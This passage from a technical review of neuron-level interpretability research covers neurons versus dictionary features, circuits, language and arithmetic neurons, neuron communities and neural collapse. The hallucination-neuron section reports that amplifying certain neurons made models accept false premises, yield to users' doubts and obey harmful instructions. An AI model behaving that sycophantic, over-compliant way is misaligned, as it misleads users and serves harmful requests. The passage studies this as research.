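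One of the researchers also judged 50 randomly chosen units of each type without knowing where they came from. The researcher could interpret 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the top-ten version, 15 autoencoder units and 27 transcoder units. The transcoder's lead came mainly from units that respond to surface patterns, such as a particular word. Between 8 and 11 units of each type responded to broader concepts. With one judge and 50 units of each type, the check can't detect small differences, but it gives little sign that dictionaries capture more concepts than neurons do.

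### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on a particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of dictionary items in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where a model should, for example, prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs.

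To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its mean and compared the score difference, m, with that of the whole model:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m(none) is the difference when all the units are fixed. Suppose the whole model gives a difference of 5, fixing all the units gives 1, and the circuit alone gives 4.6. The circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing only the units in the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same formula should give a value close to 0.

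Earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the outputs of the feed-forward layer instead of its hidden neurons. The layer's down-projection weights turn hidden activations into outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, each feed-forward layer has 14,336 hidden neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. One active neuron adds a pattern across the output coordinates, so a circuit may need hundreds or thousands of them to represent what a single neuron does. The outputs also have no elementwise nonlinearity, so their axes are not privileged. Arora and colleagues suggest this is why circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

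They also changed the attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron matters in order to pick the highest-ranked ones. Ablating every neuron separately would take too long. The standard shortcut is to multiply the change in a neuron's activation between two sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by the gradient, which is how much the score difference would change per unit of activation. The gradient varies between the two activations, so a common method, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several steps. The result can be noisy, though, and each step requires another calculation through the network.

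Arora and colleagues used RelP instead, which treats the network as linear around the input it is processing. For Swish(g) = g × σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), RelP holds σ(g) constant. With g = 3, σ(g) is 0.953 and Swish gives 2.86. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by 3 gives 3.26, more than the function's output. With σ(g) held constant, the gradient is 0.953, and multiplying it by 3 gives exactly the function's output, 2.86.

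A gated neuron then multiplies this value by u. If u is 2, the activation is 5.72, and the ordinary calculation would credit 5.72 to each factor. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication so that the credits add up to 5.72. It also treats attention patterns and the normalisation scale as constants. It needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for the researchers' version of Integrated Gradients. These simplifications affect only the ranking, because the researchers tested the circuits on the original model.

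With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder items. With RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two) gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has about 459,000 hidden neurons.

The connections between the neurons are less sparse. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Subject-verb agreement in short, templated sentences is also a simple task, with only two verb forms to choose between.

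In a harder test, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier study of a different model had used transcoders to find separate steps for "Texas" and "say a capital". Arora and colleagues found 257 relevant neurons and selected 23 by hand because their descriptions seemed meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the steps in the earlier study. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

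Rescaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions. The hand-picked groups show that some neurons have a clear role, but not that the other 234 do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder items that copy neurons

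If neurons and dictionaries both produce small, interpretable circuits, they may represent the same things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on 13 public transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They looked for "neuron features", which are transcoder features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron.

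A gated neuron has no single input direction, because it multiplies two weighted sums, g and u. But when g is large, Swish(g) is close to g, and the activation is approximately

g × u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The neuron's activation is therefore strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large. With g = 3 and u = 2, the formula gives ¼(25 − 1) = 6, close to the actual value of 5.7. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

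They then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An item counted as a neuron feature if its similarity to one neuron was above 0.6 or 0.7 for both the input and output directions. The table gives the results for four transcoders of equal size, measured two thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features among all items | Neuron features among active items |
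|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The last column is much higher because, on average, neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other items. They also made up over half of the activations in most of the other transcoders, and the lowest share was 38%, in one based on Llama 3.2 1B. Neuron features were often rare in early layers.

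Ye and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite result. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, only 3.2% of transcoder items closely matched a neuron, and 66% had no similar neuron. But they required a similarity above 0.9 for a close match and counted every item equally, however rarely it was active. Even if few of a transcoder's items match neurons, it can still use those few most of the time.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the remaining items are features that neurons miss or artifacts of the transcoder. They trained pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 32,000 items in each transcoder, roughly 9,800 appeared in both, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million items, 32 times as many, only about twice as many appeared in both (22,000), and about half of those were neuron features.

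They also compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to tiny changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored only about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other items together scored about 0.05. This suggests that, for tiny changes, the other items contribute little to the transcoder's match with the layer's computation. The researchers did not test larger interventions.

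Some of the difference between the two kinds of item may come from training. In one type of transcoder, items that didn't match neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions. In another type, most of the active ones had moved far from theirs. When a transcoder started at the neurons' own directions, 92% of its items ended up fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The number of neuron features therefore depends partly on how the transcoder was trained.

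A case study of addition gives more direct evidence that some neuron features matter. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in three transcoders, and ablating those features' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### What neurons miss

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a judge could tell which texts activate which unit. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the texts came from the highest activations, but noticeably harder when the texts came from the whole range. This fits the evidence that one neuron can respond to different things at different activation levels.

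Neurons also miss very specific features. The researchers tested 1,500 bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) and looked for the neuron and the transcoder item that best detected each one. The selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, but the bigram almost never appeared in the text that activated them most strongly, whereas for the transcoder items it did in 75.6% of cases. As with other rare classes, a neuron can have a high AUC without being a dedicated detector. A neuron that responds to many place names, for instance, would rank "New York" above almost everything else.

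For a prompt about translating the word "red" from Russian, three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and none was specific to red. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into items that were specific to red. We would expect this if the feature lies along a direction. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents the bigrams and colours that a transcoder finds.

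They also compared how well a small set of active units can replace the original layers. Keeping only the highest neuron activations gave poor predictions until they added a trained linear correction. With the correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, although the transcoder reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. They infer that part of what a transcoder captures has little effect on the model's predictions. Because of the correction, this comparison did not test the neurons alone.

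The case for neurons is strongest in late layers and at high activations, where they match dictionaries on several tests without the extra compute and errors of training another network. Neurons are also part of the model, so they can't be artifacts of a dictionary. The case for directions is strongest for rare or specific concepts and for a neuron's lower activations. A circuit of 200 neurons is not evidence against superposition, since each of those neurons could have other roles on other inputs.

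### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

The answer may also depend on how the network is built. The models described so far are mostly dense, meaning they use the whole feed-forward layer for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer is divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained probes on between 1 and 64 neurons to detect each concept. If a probe needs only one neuron, the concept has something close to its own neuron. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did almost as well as 64, whereas dense models usually needed several. They conclude that neurons in experts are less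 polysemantic than those in dense models.

The difference was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter, did less well than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Size doesn't seem to explain the result, because OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token, did better than a dense 7-billion-weight model from the same family.

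But the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. If 90% of those tokens have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and hit rate) of about 0.95. Herbst and colleagues also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives a model with many experts more chances to score highly.

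Shabalin and Piotrowski's bigram test gives similar evidence. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the selected neuron's top-activating text contained the bigram in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in dense models. This is far below the 75.6% for transcoder items. Having more neurons also gives the search more candidates, so the test doesn't show that routing itself makes neurons more specific.

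Any such advantage may be lost after the down-projection, where all the selected experts add to the same output coordinates. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and scored how specifically a description fits each output coordinate. The coordinates scored 0.268 in a standard mixture-of-experts model and 0.375 in a dense one. Giving each expert its own output coordinate raised the score to 0.523, slightly above the 0.489 of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model. This design predicted text less accurately than the standard mixture of experts, but slightly better than the dense model. They scored only one trained model of each kind, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

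## What do specialised neurons do in language models?

A language model's output classes are the tokens that could come next, so the simplest way for a neuron to specialise is to raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others.

### From a neuron to the next token

A neuron adds its output pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one list of numbers per token, to get the token scores. The neuron's direct effect on a token's score is

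change in score = a × (d · u)

Here a is the activation, d is the neuron's output pattern and u is the token's list. The dot means multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Real lists have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a text ends in "plays an", and a neuron with d = (1, −1) has an activation of 2:

| Token | u | d · u | Score without the neuron | Score with it | Probability without the neuron | Probability with it |
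|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| essential | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 21% | 84% |
| crucial | (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 58% | 4% |
| other | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 21% | 11% |

"Other" becomes less likely although its score stays the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the activation were −2, which is possible for a gated neuron, the changes would reverse and "crucial" would reach 95%.

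This calculation leaves out the neuron's effect through later layers, so it is most informative for neurons near the end of the model. It also ignores the rescaling that models usually apply to the residual stream before the unembedding, which changes the size of every contribution.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found two neurons in the third-to-last layer of Llama-3.1-8B that lower the probability of the word "fraction" and its variants. After "we could conceivably give", the model gave "fractions" a probability of 21%, which rose to 74% without the two neurons.

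Many of the best-known specialised neurons have links to something broader than a token, such as the sentiment or language of a text.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported an early case of a specialised neuron in a recurrent network, which reads a text step by step and updates the values of its hidden neurons as it goes. One neuron's value indicated whether a review was positive or negative. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) explains that researchers can find such a neuron by plotting each neuron's values and looking for one whose values fall into two groups across several sentiment data sets. They can then fix its value at +1 to generate positive reviews or at −1 to generate negative ones.

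Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested a sentiment classifier that takes the network's hidden values as input to see how much it depends on the sentiment neuron. Removing the neuron from the input barely reduced the classifier's performance and sometimes improved it. A classifier given 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one given only the sentiment neuron.

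Comparing 100 random neurons with one sentiment neuron favours the random neurons, but the result still shows that other neurons carry information about sentiment. It doesn't show how removing the sentiment neuron would affect the language model, because the classifier is a separate program. Fixing the neuron at +1 or −1 changes what the model writes, but a neuron can have this influence even if the model could work without it.

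Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the hidden values were particularly sensitive to the end of a text, so a review's last words could distort its apparent sentiment. Later work studied directions in the models' activations rather than single neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* found that a single direction captures most sentiment information across a range of tasks, and that changing the activations along it affects the models' behaviour.

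### Neurons that a probe picks and neurons the model uses

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) proposed two ways to find such neurons more systematically than by plotting them by hand. The first uses labelled text to find neurons relevant to a property, such as a word's part of speech. The second needs no labels and looks for neurons whose activations correlate across several separately trained networks, on the assumption that neurons that keep reappearing are important.

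Antverg and Belinkov (2021) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the neurons that encode a property may not be the ones the model uses. For instance, a probe for plural subjects might rank a neuron that affects only punctuation above one that raises the score of "are", because the probe uses the neurons' activations but not their output patterns.

### Neurons for languages and subjects

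Tang and colleagues select language neurons by how unevenly their activity is spread over languages, then switch them on or off. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) instead ranks neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each neuron matters for Chinese or for English. It tests 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights, ablating the highest-ranked neurons for one language and measuring prediction error on 44 new sentences in each language.

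Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons did not always harm English significantly more than Chinese. A combined test, which adds the extra harm to Chinese from the first ablation to the extra harm to English from the second, was positive in every model. But a strong Chinese effect can produce a positive sum by itself. If the Chinese neurons do 0.5 more damage to Chinese than to English, and the English neurons do 0.1 less damage to English than to Chinese, the sum is still 0.4.

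The results also changed with how importance was measured. The researchers conclude only that most models have some language-specific structure that can be located, and that which language it favours, and how cleanly, depend on the measure. Part of the problem is that an ablation can harm the target language most and still damage others.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) looked for neurons tied to domains such as mathematics, medicine and code. The paper scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, including the router's weight for its expert, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. The selections for two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of their neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Random selections would share about 6%.

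Part of the overlap within a domain comes from the router, which sends similar texts to the same experts. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues accounted for the number of selected neurons in each expert, the overlap was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected. They also report ablation results showing that the models rely on these neurons. But the selection also depended on task format. Multiple-choice questions and free-form tasks on the same subject shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, so a neuron selected for medicine may be partly specific to medical multiple-choice questions.

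### Hallucination neurons

Language models sometimes give false answers that sound plausible, which researchers call hallucinations. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict them. They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they then measured its share of the layer's output during the answer:

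contribution = ‖a d‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and h is the layer's whole output. This measure ignores the sign of the activation, so the neuron in the first example would have the same contribution at 2 and at −2, although it promotes different words at each value.

Gao and colleagues trained a probe to recognise false answers from these contributions. They added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. Gemma-3-4B had about 35 H-Neurons out of 348,160 neurons. A probe using them classified 76.9% of new trivia answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for a probe using the same number of random neurons. The probes usually worked on other kinds of questions too. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where accuracy was 43.1%, below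 the 50.6% for random neurons.

The intervention multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful instructions. On average, each increase of 1 in the factor raised the rate of such behaviour by about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some models became less compliant at intermediate factors.

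Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, which makes "hallucination neuron" too narrow a name. They acknowledge that simply scaling these neurons is not enough for reliable control, because reducing hallucinations may make a model less helpful. When they chose how many neurons to keep, they favoured settings in which suppressing the neurons did little harm to trivia performance, so a small loss there is partly a result of the selection.

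In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with stricter checks on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The probes again detected false answers. Gemma's probe reached an AUC of 0.97 on biomedical questions using eight selected neurons, but only 0.63 on general web questions using four.

The intervention had much weaker effects. The table gives the share of correct answers.

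| Change to the activations | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues take the neurons' causal role as confirmed because suppressing them had a statistically significant effect in both models. But on trivia, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only one point more than suppressing random ones. Suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should also raise accuracy, but here accuracy fell. The models may have refused to answer more often, which the scoring counted as wrong. That would fit the idea of compliance neurons, but accuracy alone can't show whether refusals increased.

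Cavus and colleagues also found that the probe could easily have selected other neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. A penalty on absolute weights is 2 whether the probe puts all the weight on one neuron or splits it equally, so which neuron it selects depends on small accidents in the data. A penalty on squared weights is 4 if one neuron has all the weight and 2 if the weight is split equally, so the probe spreads the weight over both.

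Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out. When Cavus and colleagues switched to the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were still among the highest-ranked. Resampling the training data also changed which neurons were selected. The sets for biomedical and web questions shared no neurons, although those for trivia and biomedical questions shared four. The evidence suggests that a few neurons are enough to detect hallucinations, but it doesn't identify a unique set of neurons that produces them.

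### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

The evidence for arithmetic is stronger. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The paper found that the model first adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and later converts 14 into February.

To locate this step, they searched the residual stream for a small group of directions that hold the sum. They tested the directions by copying values along them from one prompt to another. For months, copying from addition prompts usually made the model give the month that corresponds to the copied sum. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to these directions, using the score

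‖R d‖ / ‖d‖

R picks out the part of the output pattern d that lies along the chosen directions. With 16 directions in a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, a random pattern would score about 0.06. Feucht and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, which left 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski later matched these 28 neurons to transcoder features.

The researchers set either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the layer to zero. For the three calendar and clock tasks, the table covers offsets of up to one full cycle, such as 12 months.

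| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. The rest of the model still has to supply the two numbers and turn the sum into an answer. With only these neurons kept, the model made most of its errors when both numbers were large, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that matter for large sums.

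As the sum increases, each neuron's activation rises and falls in a cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and no neuron stands for a single answer. A neuron with a cycle of 10 responds similarly to 4, 14 and 24. The model can narrow down the answer by combining cycles. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4. Two of the neurons have a cycle of 2 and distinguish odd from even sums. When Feucht and colleagues ablated both, some probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring ones.

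The effects also appeared when the researchers reworded the questions. However, tests on sums and calendar questions don't show whether ablating the 28 neurons would disrupt other text, and the results come from one model.

### Groups of neurons that recur

Even if a few neurons explain a prediction, the model may use different ones for the next prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks in five models, selecting the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on each example. Neurons selected for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's selection. Ablating a task's shared neurons still harmed that task far more than ablating another task's shared neurons did. A task can therefore have its own neurons, although they are a small share of the neurons the model uses on each example.

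Li and Subramani began with tasks that people had defined. Shilov and colleagues instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly uses together, then examined what the groups do. They used about ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they estimated each neuron's influence on the model's most likely next token, ŷ:

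influence = |a × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂a|

The second factor is the gradient of the log probability. In each layer, they kept the five neurons with the most influence.

Shilov and colleagues then connected two neurons if the number of prompts in which they appeared together was at least 8 standard deviations above what chance would predict. For example, if two neurons each appear in 1% of ten million prompts, we would expect them to coincide in about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they coincide in 2,000, that is more than 30 standard deviations above the expected number. They used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which had a large influence on more than a fifth of all prompts.

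### Testing whether a group is necessary and sufficient

A community could consist of neurons that merely tend to be influential on the same prompts. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the communities on another ten million prompts, using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far an ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities. A community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

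- Setting the community's neurons to zero must change the prediction substantially, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Setting all the other neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the "always on" ones, must largely preserve the prediction, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Setting the community to zero along with those other neurons must change the prediction substantially, again by at least 0.7. Otherwise a community could pass the second test in layers that don't matter.

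If the model was originally certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

The search found thousands of communities. The table gives four examples, with the model's most likely token before and after ablation.

| What the community does | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
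| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Copies a name from earlier in the text | 7 | "should check the" | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
| Adds or subtracts | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three (88%) | four (65%) |
| Promotes "each other" | 6 | "come together to help" | each (81%) | their (67%) |

### Six neurons for "an"

Shilov and colleagues examined one community in detail. After the article "an", its six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, promote words that begin with a vowel. The community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To find out whether the model uses this community for most cases of "an", they took 8,000 random prompts that end in the article.

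Ablating the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. The probability of the model's original top token, which averaged 57%, changed by an average of 42 percentage points. Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. When the researchers kept the six neurons and four "always on" ones but ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053. For a few prompts, the prediction didn't depend on the six neurons. One was "to give you an", where the next word is almost certainly "example".

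The researchers then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, while keeping the other neurons in those layers ablated except for the "always on" ones.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
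| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |

The neuron in layer 14 has more effect by itself than any other, yet removing it changes almost nothing as long as the other five remain. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace each other. The same kind of redundancy can hide a neuron's importance in an image classifier.

Softmax makes the loss of the first neuron even harder to notice. Suppose the model is choosing between "essential" and "crucial". Without the community, "crucial" leads by 4 points, and each of the six neurons adds 2 points in favour of "essential":

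| Neurons left | Lead of "essential" | Probability of "essential" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 0 | −4 | 2% |

Every neuron adds the same amount, but removing the first causes a drop of less than a quarter of a percentage point, while removing the fourth or the fifth causes a drop of 38 points. The real neurons may interact in more complicated ways, because those in layers 12 to 14 can take the output of earlier ones as input.

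Other communities have less redundancy. In the one that copies names, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model do such groups explain?

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Even on these prompts, a community accounts only for what its layers contribute to the prediction, because attention and all the other layers continue to work normally.

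Some of the coverage is due to chance. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities without changing each community's size or layers. These shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Communities built from the neurons with the highest activations, ignoring the gradient, covered only 2.5–2.7%, so a strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons the model uses for a prediction.

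Shilov and colleagues used another language model to classify what the communities do. Of the communities, 42% dealt with common phrases and another 20% suppressed particular tokens. Only 3% dealt with grammar, but these covered 15% of the explained prompts. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, covered about 3%. The researchers caution that individual labels may be wrong or too broad.

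The other 90% of prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, as we would expect if features lie along directions. The method could also miss small groups. It looks only at the last token, so it can't find neurons that work together across several positions. It leaves out the last two of the model's 32 layers and, at each level of detail, assigns a neuron to only one community, even if the neuron has several roles. Rare behaviours may not appear often enough for their neurons to stand out. The tests also exclude predictions that don't change when the layers in question are removed, for example because attention or other layers already determine the answer. A better search could therefore find small groups for more than 10.3% of prompts.

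## Do classes leave recognisable patterns across a whole layer?

A class can leave a recognisable pattern across a whole layer even if no small group of neurons accounts for the network's answer. If a layer has 100 neurons, each input produces a list of 100 activations, which we can treat as a point in 100-dimensional space. Researchers can then compare where the points for different classes lie.

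### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a very regular arrangement in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. It develops late in training, when a network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly. They named it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

- The activations for each class gather at the class's mean.
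- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean, measured from the centre.
- The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

The size of the angle follows from the number of classes, C. Let μ_c be the mean activation vector of class c and μ_G the average of all the class means. The centred mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G, and the centred means always sum to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, then

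0 = ‖m₁ + … + m_C‖² = C + C(C − 1) × cosine

cosine = −1/(C − 1)

For three classes the cosine is −0.5, which puts them 120 degrees apart, like the three features in the superposition example. For ten classes it is −0.11, and for 1,000 it is −0.001, so the classes are almost at right angles to each other. No other arrangement puts all the classes further apart at once. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.

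Earlier layers show weaker forms of the same pattern. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) found that the pattern generally became stronger with depth in fully connected and convolutional networks.

### When networks do not collapse

Whether a network collapses depends on how researchers train it. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with cross-entropy alone. It classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but after 600 epochs the variation within classes was still more than 0.076 times the variation between them, above Rupa's threshold of 0.01 for collapse. Networks reached that threshold when Rupa switched from cross-entropy to squared error after 200 epochs. Networks with the SiLU nonlinearity (the Swish function used in gated neurons) did not clearly reach even a looser threshold of 0.05.

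Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared training algorithms in more than 3,900 runs. Networks often collapsed with the algorithm Adam but not with its variant AdamW. Both use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam adds the shrinkage to the gradient before rescaling the gradient, while AdamW applies it separately. The centred means sum to zero over the classes, so output weights that line up with them must too. With AdamW, the sum of the output weights moved away from zero during training.

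That failure concerns the output weights more than the activations. For each algorithm, Zhao and colleagues also picked the run whose output weights lined up best with the class means. In those runs, AdamW had less variation within classes than Adam (0.01 against 0.04) and came closer to the simplex (a distance of 0.14 against 0.23). A network can therefore have collapsed activations without showing the full pattern.

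Collapse doesn't seem necessary for good accuracy either. When Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of the two kinds of weight decay, the degree of collapse changed smoothly but accuracy on new images stayed almost the same. *CÆNL* (2026) cites theoretical work on shallow ReLU networks in which collapse coexisted with poor performance on new data.

The number and balance of the classes also matter. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) notes that if some classes have too few training examples, several of them can collapse to the same point. In language models, the number of classes is a more basic obstacle, because a simplex of C classes needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than the number of tokens the model chooses among. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) adds that collapse normally requires similar activations to belong to the same class. This is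 often untrue of text, since many different tokens could follow "I went to the".

### Equal spacing does not make neurons selective

Both layers in this table have collapsed perfectly. All images of the same class give the same activations, and every pair of centred class means has a cosine of −1/3.

| Class | Layer with four neurons | Layer with three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
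| Dog | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Car | (0, 0, 4, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Ship | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 2) |

In the first layer, each neuron is a grandmother cell with a selectivity index of 1. In the second, each neuron is on for two of the four classes and has an index of 0.5. Someone who measured only the lengths of the centred means and the angles between them could not tell which layer had the class-selective neurons.

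This is because rotating every vector in the same way changes what each neuron responds to but leaves the angles alone. For any rotation R,

(R m_i) · (R m_j) = m_i · m_j

The theory of collapse allows the same freedom, since in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) the best possible output weights form a simplex only "up to some scaling and rotation". Rotation usually makes some activations negative, which a ReLU layer can't produce. But subtracting the overall mean cancels any constant added to a neuron's activations, so a layer like the second one can have the same geometry without negative values.

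### When each neuron can serve only one class

A ReLU layer must have class-selective neurons if it meets one further condition, which is that the class means are at right angles before centring. For two classes i and j, this means

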